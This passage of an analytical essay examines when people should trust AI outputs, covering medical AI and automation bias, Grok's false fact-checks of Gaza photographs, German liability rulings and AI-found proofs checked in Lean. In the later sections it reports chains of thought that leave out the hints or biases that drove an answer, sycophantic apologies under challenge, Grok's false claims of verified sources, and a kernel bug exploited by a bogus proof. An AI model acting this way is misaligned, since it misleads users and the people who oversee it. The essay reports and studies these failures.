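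Reliability justifies believing a result, but Durán and Jongsma stress that acting on it takes more. Their example is a system that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Suppose it correctly puts a baby's risk at 25%. A doctor who thinks a missed infection is five times as bad as needless antibiotics should treat the baby, because the risk is above that doctor's threshold of 1 in 6, or 17%. A doctor who thinks it is only twice as bad should wait, even if both trust the system equally, because the threshold is then 1 in 3.

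Patients' values matter in the same way. A program that ranks cancer treatments by how long patients survive will give poor advice to someone who mainly wants to avoid suffering. Durán and Jongsma blame the lack of choice rather than the opacity, and say the system should offer several treatments with their risks. That is mostly right, but patients also have to know what the program ranks treatments by. A hospital can tell them this without explaining how the program calculates the ranking.

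### Failures that doctors cannot see

A system's record of reliability is useful only if someone has checked it where the system is now used. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis warning program from the software company Epic before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alarms were false.

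Those rates imply that about 70 in every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The program would catch 23 of these, miss 47 and raise about 160 false alarms. A doctor would notice many of the false alarms, but might accept them as a side effect of a sensitive alarm. The 47 misses would be much harder to notice, because those patients would look like any others for whom no alarm went off. Computational reliabilism would not have justified trust in this program, but doctors had no way of telling it from a well-tested one.

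A program can also be reliable at the wrong task. Sánchez describes an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's cost as a stand-in for how ill they were. But less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm passed over many Black patients who needed help. In a simulation, researchers replaced cost with a direct measure of illness, and the share of Black patients among those chosen rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Checking the algorithm's predictions against actual costs would never have revealed the problem.

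### How doctors respond to wrong advice

A human reader is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues tested whether radiologists do this by giving 27 of them 50 mammograms with suggested ratings on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The results in the table come from Sánchez, except for the last column, which is calculated from them on the assumption that the figures for correct advice hold for the other 28 cases.

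| Radiologists | Right when the advice was right | Right when it was wrong | Right on all 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The less experienced radiologists would have done better by copying every suggestion, as preemption would require, although their results are usually taken as a striking case of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine against the available evidence. Copying would have made them right on 28 of the 40 cases, or 70%. They did worse because they also rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions. The figures do not show how the radiologists would have done without advice, so it is hard to say how much the wrong suggestions reduced their accuracy. Real systems also make far fewer mistakes than this one.

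A July 2026 study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Automation bias in action*, did include the missing comparison. It tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 mammograms with and without AI. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of them and raised a false alarm in another 14, according to Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026). On the mammograms where the AI missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They were also less likely to look at the cancer and spent less time on it when they did, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

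These readers could find most of the cancers on their own, so this is much clearer evidence of automation bias. This finding is still consistent with the Swedish trial. Suppose an AI system misses 10 cancers in every 100. If readers' chance of spotting those 10 falls by 32 percentage points, they miss about three more cancers. AI makes up for that if it helps them find three or four more of the other 90. An earlier eye-tracking study reported by RSNA (2025) found that AI improved detection and drew radiologists' attention to suspicious areas.

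Experience seems to protect doctors better against false alarms than against misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small 2025 experiment, nine doctors looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called normal fell from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers called 63% normal with or without the false alarm. Experts can examine a false alarm and reject it, but when the AI misses something, it marks no spot for them to check, and even a reader with 14 years' experience may move on.

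If the system is good, the absence of a mark is evidence that a mammogram is normal. But a radiologist who therefore searches less carefully weakens the main check on the system's misses. It would probably be safer for radiologists to search the image before they see any marks, though this would take more time.

Training alone does not seem to be enough to protect doctors from AI errors. In a 2026 trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult a chatbot. The researchers planted serious errors in some of the chatbot's answers for half of the doctors, and those doctors reasoned significantly worse. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. In *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, Hanhart and Zohar (2026) are sceptical of such courses because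 teaching doctors to monitor their own thinking, the approach these courses extend, has not improved diagnosis.

Doctors may be no more easily misled by AI than by colleagues. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice did about as much harm when researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to AI.

### Explanations that did not protect doctors

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help doctors spot a bad model. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with sudden breathing failure. The clinicians judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They did two cases without AI, three with a normal model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately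 biased. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, in the form of images highlighting what the model had used.

| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

These changes are measured against clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0%. With the biased model, explanations recovered about two percentage points of the lost accuracy, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet the explanations had openly pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. So even an explanation that accurately shows what a model relied on can fail to alert clinicians to its bias.

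Later research is mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiographers and students, heat maps tended to make participants less sure of their diagnosis.

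*Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* reports the best result for explanations. Six breast radiologists at one hospital each read 200 mammograms, and they showed automation bias in 36.1% of the cases where the AI's advice was deliberately wrong. Highlighting the relevant areas cut this to about 17%. The sample is small, but there is a plausible reason why the result differs from that of the American study. A breast radiologist can look at a highlighted area and see that it is harmless, whereas the clinicians in the American study had to realise that bone density was a bad reason to diagnose pneumonia, or even notice that the highlighted area was bone.

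### Good advice that doctors did not use

Doctors can also lose accuracy by trusting AI too little. In a trial published in 2024, researchers gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and let half the doctors use GPT-4, a chatbot model from 2023. The median score was 76% for doctors with the chatbot and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

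By the track-record argument, the doctors should have let GPT-4 answer, but they had no record of its performance on cases like these, so they had little reason to prefer its diagnosis to their own. The researchers suggested that some doctors had written poor prompts, stuck to their first impression or dismissed correct suggestions, but did not test these explanations.

Sánchez suggests another reason. A radiologist can check a mark on an image in seconds, but to check a full diagnosis a doctor must redo much of the reasoning. If this is right, more accurate models will not help doctors much unless they also learn when to accept an answer they cannot easily check. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so ignoring their good advice may now harm patients more than it did then.

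### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can highlight them on the screen. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors using AI found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% for doctors without it.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors used to AI help perform without it. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

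The study did not randomly assign doctors to regular AI use, so it cannot show that AI caused the fall. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or something else may have changed at the centres. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts. Sánchez found no other direct evidence on the question, so the warning is based on this study alone.

Losing a skill isn't always bad. Doctors no longer diagnose diabetes by tasting urine, and no patient is worse off. The loss is more serious if the doctor's job is to catch the machine's errors. Suppose a system misses 10 adenomas in every 100, and a doctor working alone would spot 70% of those ten. Together they miss three. If the doctor's skill falls by a fifth, as the detection rate did in Poland, the doctor spots about 55% of the ten, and together they miss four or five, about half as many again. The hospital would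 probably not notice, because the combined detection rate would fall only from 97% to about 95.5%.

If doctors lost skill, AI systems would also be harder to judge. Researchers often test a system by comparing it with doctors working alone, and if those doctors have become worse, the system will look better without having improved. Sánchez proposes that hospitals regularly measure how well their doctors perform without AI. Nobody yet knows how often they would need to do this, but it would at least show whether doctors can still check the AI's work.

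### Who answers for an error

Some philosophers argue that doctors cannot be responsible for the mistakes of a system they don't understand. Durán and Jongsma reply that few doctors can fully explain an MRI scanner either, but are still responsible for how they use it. Their argument is convincing for errors that a competent doctor could have noticed, such as a visible cancer that the AI failed to mark. It is much less convincing for the sepsis program, whose misses researchers found only by studying thousands of patients. A doctor on the ward could not have run that test, though the hospitals that bought the program and the company that sold it could have.

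The law has not settled when doctors should defer to AI. Negligence normally means departing from customary practice, and there is no settled custom yet for using AI. Sánchez explains that doctors may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring information if they reject a correct one. In September 2026 Daniel Sokol reported in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, that the body handling negligence claims against England's health service had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

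Hindsight could make overruling a machine look more careless than it was. The counts in the Norwegian study imply that about 80% of cancers and 9% of other mammograms got the top score of 10. In the Swedish trial, about 8 women in 1,000 had a cancer found at screening or diagnosed later. At those rates, about 96 women in 1,000 would get a 10, and 90 of them would have no cancer. A radiologist who examines such a mammogram and clears it will usually be right. But a court will see only a case in which the cancer was there and the machine had flagged it.

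Fear of that outcome may lead doctors to follow advice they don't believe, as some of Kentucky's judges may have done. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an October 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, recorded the trainees' classifications of images separately from their treatment recommendations. When trainees classified an image correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the treatment plan to match the estimate 19.4% of the time. They combined a wrong classification with the right plan in only 4.3% of cases. The simulation does not show why. Nobody can be sued over a simulated case, so the trainees may have trusted the AI more than themselves on treatment.

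Sokol recommends that doctors be able to justify accepting or rejecting a machine's recommendation with reasons other than that the machine made it, and that they write those reasons down. This is sound advice for doctors who overrule the machine. A note that a marked spot had looked the same for six years would protect the radiologist and help an investigator. But the advice is too demanding for doctors who follow the machine if it rules out the system's tested accuracy as a reason. Nobody can give a separate medical reason for each mammogram that wasn't read a second time because of its low score. The screening programme chose to skip those second readings because of the trial, and it should be accountable for that choice.

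Dratsch, quoted by Imaging Technology News (2023), suggests that people are less prone to automation bias if they feel accountable for their own decisions. Accountability can only help if they have the time and skill to decide for themselves. In the British eye-tracking study, readers spent about 25 seconds on a mammogram with no AI prompts and 34 seconds on one with four or more. If a hospital introduces AI and then shortens the time for each image, it should share the blame for any cancer its radiologist misses for lack of time.

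## Chatbots as judges of fact

Users of X, formerly Twitter, can reply "@grok is this true?" to a post they doubt and usually get an answer within seconds. Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It takes questions about anything, unlike a mammogram program, which does one narrow task that researchers can test. Grok also gives reasons for its answers, which Loomis and CK had to go to court to request.

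Asking a chatbot has become a common way to check facts. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) cite a count of 1,555,275 English-language requests to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. According to the news site Indicator, "is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X.

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand report a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans in which chatbot fact-checks affected people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Participants' reactions split along party lines when they knew that a verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. A chatbot's authority evidently depends partly on whose chatbot it is, which is a poor guide to whether a particular verdict is right.

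### How accurate the verdicts are

Renault and colleagues had three professional fact-checkers rate 188 of the posts. Wack and Warren report that Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and that the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. By this measure, Grok did about as well as another professional would have. But if professionals disagree that often, many of the posts must have been hard to rate, and agreement with one fact-checker is weak evidence that a verdict is correct.

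*Grok, ¿esto es real?* (2026), a study by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es and the University of Jaén, reports that about four in ten of Grok's answers were wrong. The study covered 766 queries about 46 viral items from the 2026 World Cup.

As with Horizon's shortfalls, the value of a verdict also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of true posts among those people ask about. A chatbot might judge 80% of true posts and 80% of false posts correctly. If half the posts are true, 80% of its "true" verdicts will be right, but if only one in ten is true, as might happen when people ask about viral hoaxes, the figure falls to 31%.

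Ordinary questions on X seem closer to the first case. Wack and Warren took a 10% sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Among the 19,042 posts that got a clear verdict, Grok rated 51.4% as true. Those verdicts may be wrong, but when the researchers ran a smaller sample through Perplexity, the results matched 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones.

Chatbots' accuracy also depends on when they are asked. In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Google's Gemini about claims just before publishing its own articles on those claims. It found 39 major errors in five months, a count rather than an error rate. When it asked again after publication, every model that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window rejected it. Grok and one Gemini model also used Full Fact's article to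 reject a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission that they had previously accepted, but two other Gemini models still accepted it. Google objected that the test used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that its website consistently debunked the same claims.

The corrections suggest that a chatbot's verdict often repeats a human fact-checker's work. Chatbots are therefore likely to be least reliable in the first hours of a rumour, before anyone has published a check. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, which tested 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims, also suggests this. Someone who reads a fact-check and then gets the same verdict from a chatbot that relied on it still has only one source.

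### A photograph from Gaza

On 26 July 2025, Associated Press photographer Abdel Kareem Hana photographed a girl in a crowd pleading for food in Gaza City. Newspapers around the world ran the picture on their front pages. The next day, an X post that correctly placed the picture in Gaza drew more than five million views. In the replies, a user asked Grok whether the picture was from 2014. *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* (Dirga, 2025) describes what happened next.

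Grok answered yes and wrote that the photo showed a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq in August 2014, "per Reuters and multiple fact-checks". When another user asked Grok to identify the photo, it gave an exact date and the name of a Reuters photographer, Rodi Said. People then shared these answers on Facebook and elsewhere as evidence that the newspapers were wrong.

Other X users objected and added notes. At 2:59 a.m. on 28 July, Grok correctly gave Hana's name, the date and the place, and added that no match from 2014 existed. About 30 hours later, it again attributed the photo to Iraq.

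The false answer mixed real facts with a mistake. Said did photograph Yazidi refugees in 2014, including a girl of about the same age, but Dirga found no picture of his that matched. The names and dates made the answer sound well researched, but they also meant that anyone could check it by looking through Said's pictures.

Grok soon made a similar error when it said that a photo of Mariam Dawwas, a starving nine-year-old in Gaza City, had been taken in Yemen in 2018. Orsini and Mahieddine report in *Grok, is that Gaza?* that people accused Aymeric Caron, a French lawmaker who had posted the photo, of spreading disinformation. The photographer, Omar al-Qattaa, had been close enough to photograph the girl and her mother, so he was far better placed to know where they were. When users objected, Grok replied, "I base my answers on verified sources". It later admitted the error but repeated it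 the next day.

The ethics researcher Louis de Diesbach told Orsini and Mahieddine that corrections do not last partly because an objection in one conversation does not retrain the model. Adam Berry, an AI expert in Sydney, told Dirga he suspected that the original mistake came from xAI's published instructions. These told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, which may have led it to discount the newspapers.

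A second chatbot would not have helped Caron much. Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, also placed the photo of Mariam in Yemen, although Mistral had trained it partly on articles from AFP, the agency that employed the photographer. But chatbots do not always make the same error. In September 2026 Grok repeatedly called an altered photo from a White House dinner for Xi Jinping authentic, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026).

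### Reasons with every answer

Loomis could dispute only the number in his COMPAS score, whereas Grok's answer about the Gaza photo gave users a name, a date and a news agency to check. Many answers offer less. In Wack and Warren's sample, 30% of answers named or linked a source, 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 10% gave no evidence.

Many chatbots also display a "chain of thought", the text that a model generates on the way to its answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues argued in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (November 2026) that displaying this text encourages people to defer to the chatbot. Because the text reads like a person thinking ("I initially assumed X, but..."), users come to see the system as something that can think. They defer when they also believe that it is better informed or more intelligent than they are. Seeming to think is not enough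 by itself, since people can think too and are often wrong. Users may then assume that a system that does one task well is competent at others.

The paper is a conceptual argument with no experiment of its own. It cites research in which adding an explanation raised trust, even when the explanation was random, and a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to the sources. The click-through figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone checking when a shop closes has little reason to click.

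A chatbot's reasons are poor evidence that it has thought carefully, but they can still help a user find where to check the answer. Lack and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that people should stop asking chatbots for reasons. The reference to Reuters, for example, made it easier to show that Grok was wrong about the photo. The danger is that users will trust such a reference without looking it up.

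### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Grok's stated reason for the 2014 date was a Reuters photo that did not match. Something else must have led to the answer, but nobody can tell what from the answer itself. It may have been the resemblance to other pictures of refugees, or the first user's question, which already contained the year.

An explanation is faithful if it states what produced the output. A language model writes explanations as it writes everything else, by generating text that fits what came before, and it can do this without checking the text against the calculation behind its answer. An explanation written after the answer may therefore be unfaithful, like the post-hoc explanations of risk scores that Rudin criticised. A chain of thought is more likely to be faithful because the model uses it to produce the answer, but the answer can also depend on things that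 the chain of thought leaves out.

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using two models of the time, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0:

1. They took multiple-choice questions with known answers from 13 sets of reasoning problems.
2. Before each question, they showed the model a few solved examples. In the normal version, the correct option varied. In the biased version, they had reordered the options so that the correct one was always (A).
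3. They asked the model to reason step by step and then answer a new question.
4. They compared the answers in the two versions, and read the reasoning behind the wrong ones.

In another version of the test, the question included a remark that the user thought a particular wrong option was correct. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers had changed nothing else, so the bias must have caused the additional errors. Yet only one of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer mentioned the bias. The others gave reasons based on the content of the question. In one example, a model described shooting "from outside the eighteen" as part of soccer, but in the biased version it described the phrase as not common in soccer.

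People often reveal what they suspect when they ask a chatbot to check a claim. A user who writes "this is fake, right?" may get a different verdict from one who asks neutrally, and the chatbot may not mention the wording when it explains its verdict.

Newer models have done better, but still not well. In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. This study and the earlier one used different tests, so their figures are only roughly comparable. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what the most advanced models are doing.

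Another approach is to examine the model directly. Anthropic's interpretability researchers are developing tools that turn a model's internal activity into readable text. Jack Lindsey wrote for the team in December 2026 that this was proving workable and that Anthropic already used monitors based on such tools, but that they were still too unreliable to be the main safeguard. People reading a chatbot's reply on X don't have these tools and can only check the answer against outside evidence.

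### When a user objects

People often test a claim by challenging the person who made it because, as Lange noted, human authorities can reveal weakness by hesitating. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (September 2026), Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues examined whether chatbots' replies to a challenge are similarly informative.

Fourteen models answered 210 questions written for the study, on subjects such as health, law and history. A simulated user then objected, sometimes mildly ("I don't think that's quite right") and sometimes strongly ("That's completely false"). Another AI model classified the 32,340 resulting replies. In a sample, its judgments of what had happened to the original claim matched a human expert's 71% of the time, about as often as two human experts agreed with each other.

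The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with a different one in 1.5%. But they apologised, praised the objection or otherwise sided with the user in 85% of replies. They apologised explicitly in 33%, and in 59% of those, or about one reply in five overall, they left the claim unchanged.

GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. When users had asked for health advice, 57% of replies referred them to an outside authority such as a doctor. Only 6% did so for questions of fact, where a reference to a good source would be at least as useful.

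The study did not check whether the original answers were right, so it does not show which models behaved best. GPT-5.2's firmness is a strength if its answers were correct. The study does show that a chatbot's politeness does not indicate whether it has found a mistake.

Even when a chatbot fully withdraws an answer after an objection, that may be little evidence that the answer was wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and, when challenged, withdraws 15% of its answers regardless of whether they are right. It will withdraw 12 correct answers and 3 wrong ones, so a withdrawn answer is still 80% likely to have been right. If it instead withdraws 8 correct answers and 7 wrong ones, the withdrawal is some evidence of error, but the original answer is still about 53% likely to have been right. A user learns more by objecting with evidence, such as a link to the photo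 in the agency's archive, and then reading that evidence independently of the chatbot's reply.

### Reliance without an answer key

People could look up where the Gaza photo came from. Many questions people ask chatbots, such as which of two job candidates to hire, have no definite answer to look up, so it is hard to establish how often the chatbot's advice is right.

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose asking how widely a recommendation holds. They run four tests, T0 to T3, that change the question step by step and check whether the model still recommends the same option. For example, if a charity asks whether to keep its accounts in a spreadsheet or buy accounting software, and the chatbot recommends the software, the tests check whether it still does so as the question changes.

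| Test | What the user asks next | Result if the recommendation changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T0 | The same question again, several times | No warrant |
| T1 | The same question with the options in reverse order | No warrant |
| T2 | A more specific case, such as a charity with 40 payments a year | Conditional warrant |
| T3 | A broader or related case, such as a small shop | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that passes all four tests has strong warrant. One that is warranted only under certain conditions can still be useful. For example, if the chatbot recommends the spreadsheet for very small charities, the user learns that the number of payments matters and can check which case applies.

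Vardi and Sedoc tested the method on 100 questions, and on another 40 whose expected categories experts had helped set in advance. For all six models in the second test, the average result rose or stayed level as the expected category rose, and the trend was statistically significant for five. People also tended to agree more on recommendations with stronger warrant. The method captured information that the models' stated confidence did not.

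None of this shows that a recommendation is right, and Vardi and Sedoc do not say it does. People can agree on bad advice, and a model can repeat the same mistake every time. The tests are better at exposing unreliable answers than at confirming good ones. Asking about the Gaza photo several times over those three days would probably have revealed the contradiction, but a chatbot that consistently placed Mariam in Yemen would have passed T0 and T1.

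Another difficulty is deciding which changes to the question are reasonable. In the study, a second AI model wrote the variations, but human raters agreed with the intended type of change for 23 of the 24 they examined. An ordinary user can do a rough version of at least the first two tests by hand in about a minute.

### The case for asking a chatbot

Without a chatbot, most posts on X would realistically go unchecked. In X's Community Notes system, volunteers write corrections and other volunteers rate them before X displays them. Wack and Warren studied 29,294 posts that somebody had questioned, and only 3.3% carried a displayed note. Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with a displayed note. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that 11.2% of 69,157 posts that people had asked Grok about also drew a request for a note, so demand for notes far exceeds what volunteers supply.

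Chatbots can also confirm that a post is true, which other checkers rarely do. X does not display notes that confirm a post, although volunteers wrote 2,981 of them on the posts in the study. Only 11% of fact-checks by PolitiFact, an American organisation, rate a claim true or mostly true. Grok, by contrast, judged about half of the questioned posts with a clear verdict to be accurate. A quick and correct "true" can greatly help someone who is wrongly doubted, just as Caron had much to lose from a confident "false".

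The track-record argument supports asking Grok when the user would otherwise guess or trust a stranger with a grudge. A source that is right 70% of the time is clearly better than a coin toss, but no better than the photographer or a news agency that can produce the whole sequence of pictures. Under Lange's third condition, a user should stop deferring to Grok when a comparably reliable source disagrees, and the agency is more reliable than Grok about where a photo was taken.

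People could also review a chatbot's draft before the public sees it, which doesn't happen with Grok's replies. X now lets AI programs write Community Notes, and researchers tested one such program for three months, according to an abstract reposted by HumanProgress. If volunteers rate these notes as they rate others, people with different views have a chance to reject a false one.

### Who answers for a false statement

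In January 2026 a German publishing house found that Google's AI summary described it as fraudulent. When users typed the company's name into the search box, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The summary for that search began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, invoices after phone calls that never took place, and frequent name changes.

Much of this concerned other companies. The first source in the summary was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher. The publisher's lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints at that address. The lawyers then used its online form, and three weeks later Google asked for more information.

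On 28 May the regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google had argued that it was only a search engine displaying other people's information. German law requires a search engine to act only when someone reports an obvious violation, because nobody could check the whole web in advance. The court held that this protection did not apply (LG München I, 2026). The summary was Google's own statement because it reworded and arranged the material and contained claims that were on none of the linked pages. Google controlled the system and could have compared the summary with its sources.

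Google also argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court answered that a reader's ability to check a false statement does not excuse whoever made it. It added that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to read all the sources anyway. This is a good reply to any company that promotes a chatbot as a source of answers and then tells people not to rely on it.

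Without this rule, the publisher would have had little protection. It could not sue the law firm or the other websites, because they had never accused it. If Google had been required to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have been liable for a false statement that took some work to disprove.

The court did not accept every complaint. It refused to ban a statement that the publisher worked with a debt collection company, because the statement did little harm to the publisher's reputation and the publisher had not shown that it was false.

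LG Hamburg (2025) had already applied similar reasoning to Grok. In a reply on X, Grok had stated that the campaign group Campact received a large share of its money from the German government. Campact denied this, and xAI offered no evidence. The court held that xAI had adopted the statement by presenting it on Grok's account. It also counted it against xAI that Grok describes its answers as based on facts, which leads users to give them special weight.

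These are early decisions in interim proceedings. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes related rulings from Frankfurt and Hamm. The Hamm ruling can be appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

The Munich court compared the summary with the linked pages and asked Google for evidence that the accusations were true, so it did not need to know how the model had produced them. CK and the SCHUFA customers had to fight for an explanation of how their scores were calculated, because they had no other way to show that a score was wrong. A false statement of fact is easier to challenge than a credit score, even when the model that produced it is far more complex than a credit-scoring model.

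But the remedy is for the person or company that a statement harms. The readers who believed that Hana's photo came from Iraq had no similar claim. An order against one false statement also does not make the chatbot's next answer more accurate.

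## Mathematical proofs found by AI and checked by computer

Users who doubted Grok's answer about the Gaza photograph had to look for evidence elsewhere. A mathematical proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion, so anyone who can check the steps can confirm the result without knowing who or what wrote them. In 2026 AI systems proved many conjectures that had been open for years, often in a form that a computer can check.

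### The Aaronson-Ambainis proof

In the late 2000s the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture about when quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones. The best-known quantum algorithm, Peter Shor's method for factoring large numbers, uses a repeating pattern hidden in the problem. Aaronson and Ambainis asked whether quantum computers could have a similar advantage on random data, which almost never contain such a pattern.

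They reduced this to a question about polynomials. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), an announcement by the startup Physical Superintelligence, pictures a polynomial as a dial connected to on-off switches. Each group of at most *d* switches adds or subtracts a fixed amount when all its switches are on, and the reading always stays between 0 and 1. In one example there are four switches, W, X, Y and Z, each worth 1 when on and 0 when off:

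reading = 0.1 + 0.5Z + 0.2WX + 0.1Y.

A switch's influence is the squared change in the reading when someone flips it, averaged over all the settings. Switch Z always changes the reading by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Switch W changes it by 0.2, but only when X is on, so its influence is half of 0.04, or 0.02. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that, however many switches there are, some switch has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, where *v* is the variance of the reading.

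In the quantum case, the switches are the bits of the data and the reading is the probability that the quantum computer outputs yes. The number *d* is at most twice the number of times the quantum computer looks at the data. An ordinary computer can estimate the probability by looking at one influential bit after another until the remaining bits hardly matter. If the conjecture is true, for yes-or-no questions on nearly all random inputs, the ordinary computer never needs exponentially more looks at the data than the quantum one.

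In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein thought they had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Aaronson reported in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that they withdrew the proof after Paata Ivanishvili found what looked like a fatal flaw in one intermediate result. In 2026 PSI's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, produced a complete proof on the third day of a run. Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepted it. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August then read the proof and wrote an explanation of it.

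In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because Lean had certified it and human experts had reviewed and understood it. He noted that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. Lean's certificate protects against errors that human readers can miss, such as the flawed lemma in 2019. The experts could also tell him whether the theorem was the one he and Ambainis had in mind.

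### Why a small trusted program is enough

In a formal proof, every step follows from the basic rules of logic and mathematics, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. A short proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might look like this:

1. *a* = 2*m*, because *a* is even.
2. *b* = 2*n*, because *b* is even.
3. *a* + *b* = 2*m* + 2*n*, from steps 1 and 2.
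4. 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), by the rule *xy* + *xz* = *x*(*y* + *z*).
5. *a* + *b* is even, because it is twice a whole number.

To check step 4, a program puts 2, *m* and *n* in place of *x*, *y* and *z* in the rule and compares the result with the step, symbol by symbol. If the author had written 2*m* + 2*n* = 2*mn*, the comparison would fail and the program would reject the proof. Long proofs need far more steps, but the program checks each one just as mechanically. A long proof can also use theorems from Lean's library of nearly 300,000.

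Checking a proof takes only patience, even when finding it took great ingenuity. Similarly, finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication, even if it came from a lucky guess.

Lean checks proofs in a small part of its code called the kernel. Other software, including AI, helps write the proof, but none of it has to be reliable, because the kernel will reject a bad step. The AI also doesn't have to be able to explain how it found the proof. A chatbot's stated reasons may differ from what produced its answer, but a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found.

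### When the checker is wrong

The kernel is still a program, and programs have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, or tripled and increased by one when odd. Lean accepted the invalid disproof because it exploited a missing check in the kernel, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

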